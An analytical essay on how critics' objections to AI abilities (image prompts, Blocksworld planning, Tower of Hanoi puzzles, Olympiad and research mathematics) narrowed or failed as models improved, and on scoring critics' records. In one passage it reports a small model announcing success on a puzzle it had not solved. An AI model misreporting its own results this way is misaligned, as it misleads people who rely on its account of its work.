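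Some of the evidence suggests that models did more than memorise. Alexander tried a similar new example alongside each of Marcus's prompts to check whether OpenAI had added the originals by hand, and concluded that it hadn't. A commenter on the GPT-4 result reworded a couple of the prompts and found that the model did just as well. Caplan's second exam was new. Marcus himself asked GPT-4o to draw a scientist in a nightclub holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, and it did so correctly.

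Jessica Taylor's 2023 prediction allowed for memorisation. She gave a prompt asking for a sequence of 20 words in which certain words occurred exactly two or three times in a row. She thought models might solve this exact prompt by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people found easy. At the end of 2025 she marked her prediction false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from models trained to reason. Her case isn't in the table because she gives only the year.

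The same image model, GPT-4o, still failed on harder prompts. Marcus asked it four times for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed each time. It also failed on Alexander's own new prompt, about a fox with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. Marcus takes failures like this as a sign that the model succeeds mainly on prompts people have already discussed. But long prompts are harder even without memorisation. If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will draw a scene with four details correctly 66% of the time and one with ten details only 35%. Separating the two explanations would require comparing old and new prompts with the same number of details.

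Fame also affects which cases people remember. Alexander wrote about the picture bet because he had won it, and admitted he was gloating. People who try an old failure on a new model have less reason to publish if the model still fails, and nobody retests most forgotten complaints. All the cases here were chosen after many of the results were known, so the median describes well-known objections that people cared enough to retest. A fair estimate for objections in general would again need a list compiled before the results were known, including dull objections.

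### Whether they narrowed first

Most of these objections disappeared without narrowing first. Caplan bet that AI would fail his exams and later expected to lose, and the model's mark rose from a D to an A from one release to the next. LeCun had said "never", and there is no sign that he first moved to "sometimes" on this example. The errors in the table of states also had no intermediate stage, because a better model was already on sale.

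Marcus's two lists are less clear-cut. In 2020 he called GPT-2 unreliable, so he had no claim that it "cannot" do something to weaken later. In 2022 he conceded that later models were more often right, and he guessed that making GPT-4 fail might take three paragraphs instead of one. This narrowed his criticism, and nine months later GPT-4 solved all 15 prompts. But he was replying to a retest in which most of the prompts had already been solved, so his concession added little to the test results.

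Only the picture bet had a long, visible period of partial success. The judges passed one prompt in September 2022 and two in January 2024, and the winning result came 33 months after the first pass. Even so, prediction market users misjudged the timing. They gave a 62% chance that a model would win the bet by the end of 2023, but the best model was one prompt short. The judges' scores were the warning, and a forecaster could have followed them without knowing what Vitor thought.

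## Two objections followed over time: planning and mathematics

Most of those objections have only two or three dated readings, too few to show how critics' words changed as models improved. Planning has a fuller record because Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested successive models on the same puzzles since 2022 and published its opinions as it went. Mathematics has no comparable group, but its results are firmly dated, and computers can now check many of them.

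### Blocksworld under two names

Planning, in this research, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A standard example is Blocksworld, which has a table, a few coloured blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down there, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. It can't lift a block with another block on top, or stack anything on a block already covered.

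Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, give a problem with four blocks. Red stands on blue, yellow stands on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. Yellow is in the way, so the shortest plan has four steps:

1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put yellow down.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

A simple program can check any proposed plan by carrying it out. A plan that began with "pick up orange" would fail at once, because yellow is on top.

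Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and "the hand is empty" becomes a statement about "harmony". The third step above would be to attack orange. The prompt still gives the rules for every action, so the new words don't affect a solver that works from the rules. Drew McDermott introduced disguises like this at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the programs didn't depend on particular puzzles. With the disguise, a language model can't rely on what it has read about blocks and tables. A stronger disguise uses random strings of letters and digits.

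### "Still can't plan"

The 2022 paper tested GPT-3 and concluded that language models were far from being able to do planning tasks that "pose no issues to lay people". It also argued that the popular tests of arithmetic word problems, on which models had begun to do well, were too simple to be much evidence of reasoning.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, May 2023) reported results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The group also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 of them (78%) found a valid plan. The table adds scores the group published in September 2024. Each score is the model's best from a plain prompt with at most one worked example.

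| Model | Released | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 35% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 63% | 4% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 98% | 53% |

The group's wording hardly changed while the figures in the middle column rose from 1% to 63%. It wrote in 2023 that models "can't plan even in a simple common sense domain", and in 2024 it again used "LLMs Still Can't Plan" in a title. *What's the Plan?*, a February 2024 paper by other researchers, also concluded that language models lack "essential search and world modeling capabilities".

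The last column shows why the group didn't soften its objection. If a model solves a puzzle about blocks but fails the same puzzle reworded to be about feasting, it is probably relying on familiar words. When the group gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the disguised puzzle back, its score rose only to 10%. But the 2023 paper also contained an early sign of later progress. When a checking program pointed out the errors in GPT-4's plans and let it try again, up to 15 times, it solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems it had previously failed. With the same help, it solved five of 50 disguised problems.

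OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering. Within a week of its release, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, had tested it and changed their objection. They could still claim that LLMs can't plan because they classed o1 as a new kind of system, a Large Reasoning Model. But o1 had overturned their 2022 objection by beating the 78% that people had managed on the task it named. They acknowledged this result, calling it a "quantum improvement", so they did not shift the goalposts.

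o1-preview's results would have been hard to predict from either the wording of the objection or earlier models' scores. Between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, the odds of success on plain Blocksworld doubled about every seven months. At that rate, models would have reached 98% in early 2027, but o1-preview reached it two months after Llama 3.1 came out. Earlier scores on the disguised puzzles showed no trend to extrapolate.

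The new objection was that o1 was expensive, was not robust and came with no guarantees. On 110 larger problems, with six to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, its score fell to 24%. When the researchers made 100 of the small problems impossible, o1 correctly identified only 27 and wrote full plans for 54. When problems used random names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Running o1 on 100 problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all the small problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

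Most of this was already in the group's earlier work. The group had pointed out in 2022 that models offer no guarantees, and it had used the disguises since 2023. The concern with cost was new, and the group had not measured efficiency before because an ordinary model's running time depends only on how much it writes, not on how hard the problem is.

Accumulated errors alone can't explain the fall from 98% to 24%. Even if every small problem had needed only two steps and every large one 40, a constant error rate per step would have left o1 with 64% on the large ones. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped how much the preview version could reason, which may have lowered its score. A similar question about limits came up the next year.

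### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

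The models started well but deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks, breaking the rules or repeating positions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes in its summary that the models also wrote less once a puzzle was too hard for them. Shojaee and colleagues then supplied the solution procedure, so the models only had to carry it out. This barely helped on either the Tower of Hanoi or a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, and the researchers concluded that reasoning models have trouble executing logical steps.

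Critics replied that long solutions need more tokens, or word fragments, than a model can write. If each move takes ten tokens and a model can write 65,536, the moves for 12 disks would fit, at about 41,000 tokens, but those for 13 would take about 82,000. Reasoning also uses tokens, so models might reach the limit with somewhat fewer disks. But models had already started to fail by nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens for the moves.

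Small errors may explain more. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and cannot go back will finish seven disks 28% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and nine disks less than 1% of the time. On a chart this looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, although the accuracy of each move hasn't changed. Large improvements also look small, because cutting the error rate tenfold adds only about three disks.

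In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs made up of a person and their agent cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there. Some of the larger versions had no solution, so the models could not have solved them. Shojaee and colleagues answered that this didn't affect their conclusion, because performance had mostly collapsed with only three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves. Output limits and accumulated slips would not easily explain failure on such a short puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* re-tested the models and supported each side on one puzzle. Models still stumbled at around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, but they solved large River Crossing puzzles once the impossible ones were removed.

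Small models kept failing in the same way. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk tower, broke the rules on the 23rd, and announced success at move 63 of 127. The largest models were writing much longer solutions by then. GPT-5, which came out two months after the Apple paper, solved a lift-control puzzle without running any code, and its valid plan had 1,729 steps, more than a ten-disk tower needs. One success on a more repetitive puzzle doesn't show that the model is reliable, but it rules out a general inability to carry out a thousand steps in order.

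### Language models against planning programs

In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward and concluded that "even the best-performing models do not achieve robust planning". In November 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reached nearly the opposite conclusion with newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They have since added models from 2026.

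They wrote 360 new tasks in eight puzzle types. Some tasks involved as many as 477 blocks or plans longer than a thousand steps. The planning programs had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory for each task, and the language models could not use tools. A separate program checked every plan.

| Solver | Standard tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, a common baseline planner | 204 | 204 |
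| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Corrêa and Seipp helped write Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favour the model that beat it. But the margin was narrow and came from four of the eight puzzle types. Scorpion Maidu did better on the other four, and on the one about planetary rovers it solved 31 tasks to Gemini's 16. The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 also makes progress look more sudden than it was, because GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model, although OpenAI already had reasoning models when it released GPT-4.1.

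Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks when the puzzles were disguised. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised a puzzle from its structure despite the random names, so it may have been recalling similar puzzles from its training. But Corrêa and colleagues report that it recognised only four of the eight types. It solved seven fewer tasks on those four and seven fewer on the other four, so memory can't explain much of the result.

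The remaining objection is mostly about computing power and guarantees. The planners usually need seconds on a single processor, whereas the models need clusters of specialised chips. Conventional programs are still far better at finding the shortest possible plan. But a checker that needs little computing power can discard invalid plans before anyone acts on them.

### From sums to Olympiad medals

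Early objections about mathematics concerned mistakes in simple sums, such as GPT-2's failure to count four cookies. In 2023 Marcus complained about multiplication. The same year OpenAI let ChatGPT run code, which multiplies without error, so the complaint then applied only to a model working unaided. Some people seem never to have dropped the complaint. McBurnett, in *After the heroes* (November 2026), still hoped that the latest results would convince doubters that AI is no longer bad at arithmetic.

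Competition problems came next. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the best school students in each country six problems that require proofs. Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard in 2024. *Nature* published the paper on that result in November 2025, according to a timeline on the website of Lean, the proof-checking language. DeepMind and OpenAI had both reached gold four months earlier. In July 2026 AFP reported, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had earned full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants did.

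Models earned silver at the Olympiad, gold a year later, and full marks a year after that, so anyone following the medals could see a long intermediate stage. Marcus's statements didn't reflect it. About three months before the gold, he was still stressing models' Olympiad failures.

Other objections had already shifted to a different, harder task before the gold medal. *What's next for AI and math*, an article from mid-2025, accepted that the newest models had mastered the kind of problem given in high school, but saw "a huge difference" between those problems and the ones professional mathematicians spend their careers on. Models did hardly any research mathematics, so nobody was saying that they did it unreliably.

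### Open problems

That began to change in May 2026, when AI refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem* quotes two explanations of how a model could find such a counterexample. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI credited the model's knowledge of all of mathematics and its skill at combining existing tools. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester thought AI was most useful for exploring a thousand dead ends to find a connection that people had missed.

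In June mathematicians set AI models ten research-level questions, the second batch in a series called First Proof. The best model solved six or seven. Howlett (2026) covered the result under the title *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and a week later the Gulf News headline was *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. With only ten questions, the model's true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about a third to nearly nine in ten. Even so, models had gone from doing hardly any research mathematics to solving most of a set that specialists considered hard.

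Much more famous problems were solved that autumn. In September OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. It released hundreds more results in October, two of which stand out.

The first was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and limits how sharply waves can focus when one averages over time. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), its models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which mathematicians proved in three dimensions only in 2025.

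The second concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that many conditions all hold, each of them like "A or B or not C". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, whatever the method, each extra variable would multiply the work on the hardest cases by at least some fixed factor greater than 1. AI refuted it with a method that takes 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI published its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic published another, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of it on 16 October with no human input.

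Nothing in the objections pointed to either result beforehand. Critics list tasks they expect a machine to fail at. Many computer scientists had based work on the assumption that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, so hardly anyone would have thought to say that AI couldn't refute it.

The Riemann hypothesis was on everyone's list. If it is true, the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a smooth estimate, so the estimate for primes up to a trillion would be off by at most about a million. In August 2026, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to prove it. Claude couldn't, but it improved a related bound. In early October, the headline of Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* described this as a failed attempt that had led a mathematician to a breakthrough.

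The proof followed about seven weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement. The timeline in the announcement starts on 6 October with a related idea from OpenAI and ends on 16 November, by which time Alpöge and Claude had proved a more general version. The decisive idea therefore seems to have come within days of the headline about failure.

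Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step.

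### Which changed first

The table compares the date of each result with the date critics changed their objection. For a model's result, the date is the month the model was released.

| Result | What critics had been saying | When they changed it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview solves small Blocksworld problems, September 2024 | Models can't plan | With the result | None |
| GPT-5 matches LAMA on long plans, August 2025 | Models plan, but not robustly | Before, in September 2024 | 11 months |
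| Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matches the best planner on disguised tasks, 2026 | Models plan, but not robustly | Before, in September 2024 | At least 15 months |
| GPT-5 writes a valid plan of 1,729 steps, August 2025 | Reasoning models collapse on long puzzles | No earlier change | None |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Models fall far short on Olympiad problems | No earlier change | None |
| AI refutes an Erdős conjecture, May 2026 | Models do school problems but not research | Before, by mid-2025 | About 11 months |
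| OpenAI releases hundreds of results, October 2026 | The best model earns a C-minus on research problems | Before, in June 2026 | 4 months |
| Local smoothing and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 2026 | Nothing specific | No objection to change | None |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude tried and failed | After | None |

Kambhampati's group is the best example of early warning. It moved from "can't" to "not robustly" in September 2024, and language models matched planning programs about a year later. That lead time is close to those calculated earlier from METR's data on software tasks. But the group changed its position because of o1's scores, which it published in the same paper, so someone who read only the table of scores would have had the same warning. The same is true of First Proof, where the "C-minus" was itself the score.

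The endpoints can also be disputed, because the group never said what success rate would count as robust. If it meant plans that are guaranteed to be correct at a reasonable cost, its objection has stood for more than two years.

In mathematics, critics moved in mid-2025 from school problems to research. This doesn't fit the usual pattern of narrowing objections, because research is a new task, not an unusual case of the old one. A forecaster could have learned from this change which task came next, but not whether it would take models one year or ten to do it.

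### What critics of AI mathematics say now

Four objections have followed the autumn's results, none of them about whether the theorems are true. Marcus raised the first, that people guided the work. Alpöge writes that he proposed combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and steered Claude to the right setting, after which it "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude decided how long a certain chain of constructions should be, a choice Alpöge thought would astonish mathematicians. By his account the result was a joint achievement, and it is unknown how much Claude could have done with a less expert partner.

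Critics raised this concern before the Riemann proof. In 2023 Kambhampati's group refused to count planning tests in which people kept prompting the model, because the people might be doing the planning, as Clever Hans's questioners had done the horse's sums. But guidance can't fully explain the autumn's results, because Claude found the core of the 3-SAT method alone. The objection would be easy to score if a laboratory published a log of what people had contributed to each theorem.

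Another objection is that laboratories announce the theorems their models prove and seldom the ones they fail to prove. If OpenAI's models tried a thousand open problems to get October's 377 results, they solved 38% of them, but if they tried ten thousand, they solved less than 4%. Either rate would be remarkable, but they imply very different chances that a model will solve the next problem someone gives it.

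Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks this doubt was reasonable until November, since AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance, for decades, as a warning sign. That makes it a precommitted line of sorts, but too distant by Carlini's standard, since models had proved hundreds of lesser theorems first. The same company had also tried it in August and failed, so even here the public learned of a success that followed at least one failure.

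A third complaint is that the proofs don't help anyone understand. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from, and that the AI proofs are none of these. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000.

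Part of this complaint was already out of date when Landymore's article appeared on 28 November. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) records that someone had posted a 76,000-line version three days earlier. Length was the easiest part of the objection to measure, and the proof had become more than two hundred times shorter in five days. The new version is still computer code, though, and a shorter proof isn't necessarily an enlightening one.

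The rest of the complaint could also become a test. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants his field to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof for them. Someone could ask a model to write an account of the Riemann proof for number theorists, then check whether readers could use the method on a related problem. If De Toffoli and Duede would accept success at that as understanding, forecasters could estimate when a model will pass this test.

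Some critics also doubt whether the results are useful. In *What AI math is like*, a post on the blog of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, vitalik.eth (2026) observes that most of AI's new algorithms are "galactic", meaning that their fixed overhead is so large that they beat existing algorithms only on inputs bigger than anyone will ever have. He lists the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among the recent discoveries. He allows that some results are exceptions to this pattern, and he reports rumours of an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that might become practical. Like those who object to the cost of planning, these critics accept that the model did the task but question whether anyone should pay for it.

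### The search for high-rank curves

The most specific limit anyone has described recently concerns elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions. Some curves have infinitely many of these solutions, but a few starting points generate them all. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points required. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether the rank has a maximum.

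Konstantin Kakaes gave the history in his Quanta Magazine column, *Transformation*, on 19 November 2026, under the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and his colleague Ava Howell announced curves of rank 30 and 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reported that Claude had needed only days to find them. On 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that Elkies, Klagsbrun and the amateur Samuel Li had taken the record back with a curve of rank at least 32.

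Since then the search has stalled. Li estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves, and three of them have rank 32 or more. All the records depend on a method that Elkies devised in 2006. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb told Quanta Magazine that AI is "a real participant in the search", but that a person had built the geometric object behind the search two decades ago. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three curves, had half expected a new record every week, which would have suggested that somebody had a secret method for reaching any rank, but that did not happen.

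This is a fair description of where the search stood, but it is weak evidence of a limit on AI in particular, because Combes saw no hint that any human or computer had the missing idea. Alpöge released the Riemann proof the next day, so number theory as a whole was clearly not beyond the models.

The curves are still a more useful objection for a forecaster than most, because the record is a public number that anyone can check. Deciding which result matters is harder. A curve of rank 33 might come from just a few more months of searching with Elkies's method. A proof that ranks have a maximum, or that they don't, would show that somebody had found the new idea, but like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it may be too far off to give much warning.

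## Scoring critics' records and complaints in bulk

Somebody picked each of the cases so far because it was interesting, often already knowing how it had turned out. Scoring everything a critic has written avoids this selection. But the scorer must then decide, sometimes thousands of times, what counts as a claim and whether it came true, and these decisions can affect the score more than the critic's actual record does.

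### Every claim in a newsletter

Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (March 2026) covered 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022. Claude scored every claim using its knowledge of the evidence as of 2 March 2026. As a cautious cross-check, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' own documents. Among claims that evidence could settle, Goldblatt found that Marcus was right more often than wrong, and most accurate when he was specific and technical.

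The results varied by topic. In a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Goldblatt said the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucination and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble. Claims that "deep learning is hitting a wall", a phrase from the title of an essay Marcus published in March 2022, did worst. Marcus made such claims more often over time, even as more evidence contradicted them.

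One reader concluded from the yearly results that Marcus was becoming more accurate. Another thought he had learned to criticise models only where most people agreed with him, and kept his larger claims too vague to refute. If the second reader is right, a critic's accuracy is a poor guide to progress, because a critic who seems to show good judgement by being right more and more often may just be retreating to a weaker objection each time models improve.

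Many of the supported claims were also trivial. For example, one reader found "a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", presumably about an AI-generated picture. Counting claims equally lets statements like this outweigh the ones people argue about. If a critic makes nine true observations about models' mistakes and wrongly concludes from them that the models will never be useful, a simple count gives the critic a score of 90%. Another reader suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would earn less credit when the critic used it to support a false one.

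Repetition distorts the count too. A critic who writes every week that models still invent facts is making one claim many times, so 120 claims about hallucination may include only a handful of separate ones. Claude's verdicts on them differed, so either the claims varied considerably or Claude was inconsistent. Nobody can tell which, because Claude stored its verdicts without reasons or sources. When a reader asked why Claude had supported a claim that Tesla's product names might cause deaths, Goldblatt could point to official investigations, but these weren't in the dataset.

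No person checked the verdicts, as several readers complained. Goldblatt accepted that it was circular to have language models score claims about language models, and called the dataset a better guide to patterns than to single claims. He pointed out that both models agreed on the groups of claims scored with high confidence, which concerned security flaws and the bubble. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes. People could quickly score 200 randomly chosen claims by hand and estimate how often Claude was wrong to within about seven percentage points.

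### A harsher verdict on Ed Zitron

Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about how well predictions hold up, reached a very different result for Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public-relations firm. Zitron was the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had come across. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu judged him "wrong on roughly everything" and thought his reasoning was as poor as his predictions.

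Luu had seen a list of Zitron's failures on Reddit and worried that its compiler had picked the worst. He therefore asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, and read the posts it linked to. He decided that ChatGPT had misread some of them, usually in a way that made Zitron look wrong. He then removed predictions that were unfalsifiable or almost certain to come true.

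The compiler of the Reddit list marked Zitron wrong because OpenAI had not collapsed within 12 to 24 months. But according to Luu, Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and OpenAI raised the money. Luu still didn't give him credit, because any company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other.

Goldblatt counted easy claims and Luu didn't, which probably explains part of the difference between their results. Luu points out that near-certainties also distort more careful measures such as the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a pundit is 99% sure of ten bold predictions and all ten fail. The score is 0.98, almost as bad as possible. If the pundit adds 990 statements that nobody doubts, each with a probability of 99.99%, and all of them are right, the average falls to about 0.01, which is nearly perfect.

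Zitron's claims about what models cannot do hardly narrowed over time. In 2024 he argued that models had gone about as far as they could, partly because hallucinations would not become rarer. That December he wrote that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". He admitted limited improvement only in mid-2026. Kambhampati's group, by contrast, changed its objection about models' ability to plan within a week of o1-preview's release. Two critics of the same technology can therefore differ by well over a year in how quickly they respond to it, and averaging their statements would mostly measure which critic wrote more.

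Zitron's claims did become harder to test. He wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer dated predictions after that. Vaguer claims are harder to refute, so making them would improve a critic's score even if the critic's judgement stayed the same. Dropping a date also differs from narrowing a claim, because the claim rules out less but the critic hasn't conceded anything about what the models can do.

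Luu's review also has weaknesses. He scored the predictions alone, knew whose they were, and plainly had little respect for their author. He says that reading many bad arguments in a row makes him careless, and a reader corrected him about whether one prediction concerned GPT-5 or the earlier GPT-4.5. He thinks a proper review would need a team scoring independently.

Luu chose his subjects more carefully in an earlier study of futurists. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so his own opinion of them could not affect who was included. One was Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers often say that 86% of his predictions came true. Luu checked the same predictions and put the figure at 7%. The gap is a reason to be wary of scores that forecasters give themselves, and it shows how generously a judge can grade loosely worded predictions.

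### Seven out of seven, or three and a quarter

At the start of 2025, Marcus also reviewed seven predictions he had made for 2024. He judged them all "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He later asked a critic to assess the same list. The critic compared each prediction with its opposite, judged which fitted 2024 better, and gave partial credit.

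| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus's score | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | 1 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 1 | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 | 1 |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | 1 | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | 1 |
| Modest lasting adoption by companies | 1 | 0 |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 1 | 0.1 |
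| Total | 7 | 3.25 |

Marcus and the critic hardly disagreed about what had happened in 2024. Three predictions account for 2.9 points of the 3.75-point gap between their scores, and each depends on a word that Marcus had not defined. He had named GPT-5 as his yardstick for a "massive" advance, and GPT-5 did not appear, but the critic thought the new reasoning models were a massive advance under another name. The critic also counted Nvidia's enormous earnings as profits from AI, which Marcus had meant to exclude. Finally, the critic counted widespread attempts to use AI as adoption, and Marcus replied that trying something out is not adopting it.

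Marcus complained, reasonably, that he got no credit for saying that GPT-5 would not arrive. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that it would be out before January 2025. A correct prediction against those odds is more informative to forecasters than a prediction that hallucinations will continue. But both scoring methods gave every prediction the same weight, however surprising it was.

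The list for 2025 was an improvement, because Marcus sorted his 25 predictions by confidence. By his own count, he got 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones right. That is a good result for high-confidence predictions, but in nine of the 17 he predicted that something would "continue", such as reasoning errors, copyright lawsuits or OpenAI's habit of showing products long before their release. Anyone who expected 2025 to resemble 2024 would have scored well on those. A comparison with a forecaster who predicted no change would show whether Marcus knew more than that.

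The argument over "hitting a wall" also depends on wording. In Fortune (2025), Marcus quotes the 2022 passage he considers central, which says there were "serious holes in the scaling argument", the idea that models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. In another post, he concedes that he did not foresee in the essay how well OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work, but he calls the essay "bang on" in most other respects. His critics on Hacker News were scoring the title, and deep learning plainly did not stop improving. The narrower claim, that adding scale alone would bring diminishing gains, is still arguable. Researchers can't tell which of the two claims Marcus got right from a dataset that records only "hitting a wall".

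### Claims about capability and claims about money

All these records mix statements about what models can do with statements about the companies that sell them. Only about seven of Marcus's 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 concern what models or robots can do. The rest are about matters such as profits, regulation, lawsuits, electricity and jobs. A forecaster of capabilities should score only the predictions about capabilities, because a company can fail while its models keep improving. Luu similarly argues that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, existing models would go on changing how people work.

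Some of Zitron's clearest errors were about business. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", and its revenue then grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. He said someone at Google should lose their job for forecasting 500 million Gemini chatbot users by the end of the year, and Gemini reached 750 million. These are serious errors, but they would count against him equally if the models had not improved at all.

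Readers can also move a statement from one group to the other after the fact. In 2024 Zitron wrote that "AI video won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year". The commenter simianwords, who collects his predictions, thought that anyone comparing old and new videos could see Zitron was wrong. Someone replied that Zitron meant "fixed" as a viable business that justified its cost, and that the prediction had therefore come true.

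The mixture affects trends as well as totals. Between mid-October and mid-November 2026, the front page of *Marcus on AI* (Marcus, 2026) listed 12 posts, and none of their titles named a task that models couldn't do. Most were about markets and companies, including a $2.5 trillion fall in share prices and the possibility that the bubble had "finally" popped. Someone counting capability complaints would have seen them almost disappear from the list that month, though Marcus had not withdrawn any.

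Dates also matter more for financial claims. A forecast that the bubble will burst can't fail until its deadline passes, and many such forecasts have none. Some of Goldblatt's readers said it was premature to score them as contradicted in March 2026 because no crash had come, and they were probably right. It would be fairer to score them as open, without giving the critic credit for them.

### Fourteen thousand papers on limitations

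Research papers offer a larger sample than any critic's newsletter, and their writers usually say what they tested. For their survey *LLLMs* (limitations of large language models), Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. Of these, 18,578 came from leading conferences and a journal, mainly in language processing, and the rest came from the preprint server arXiv.

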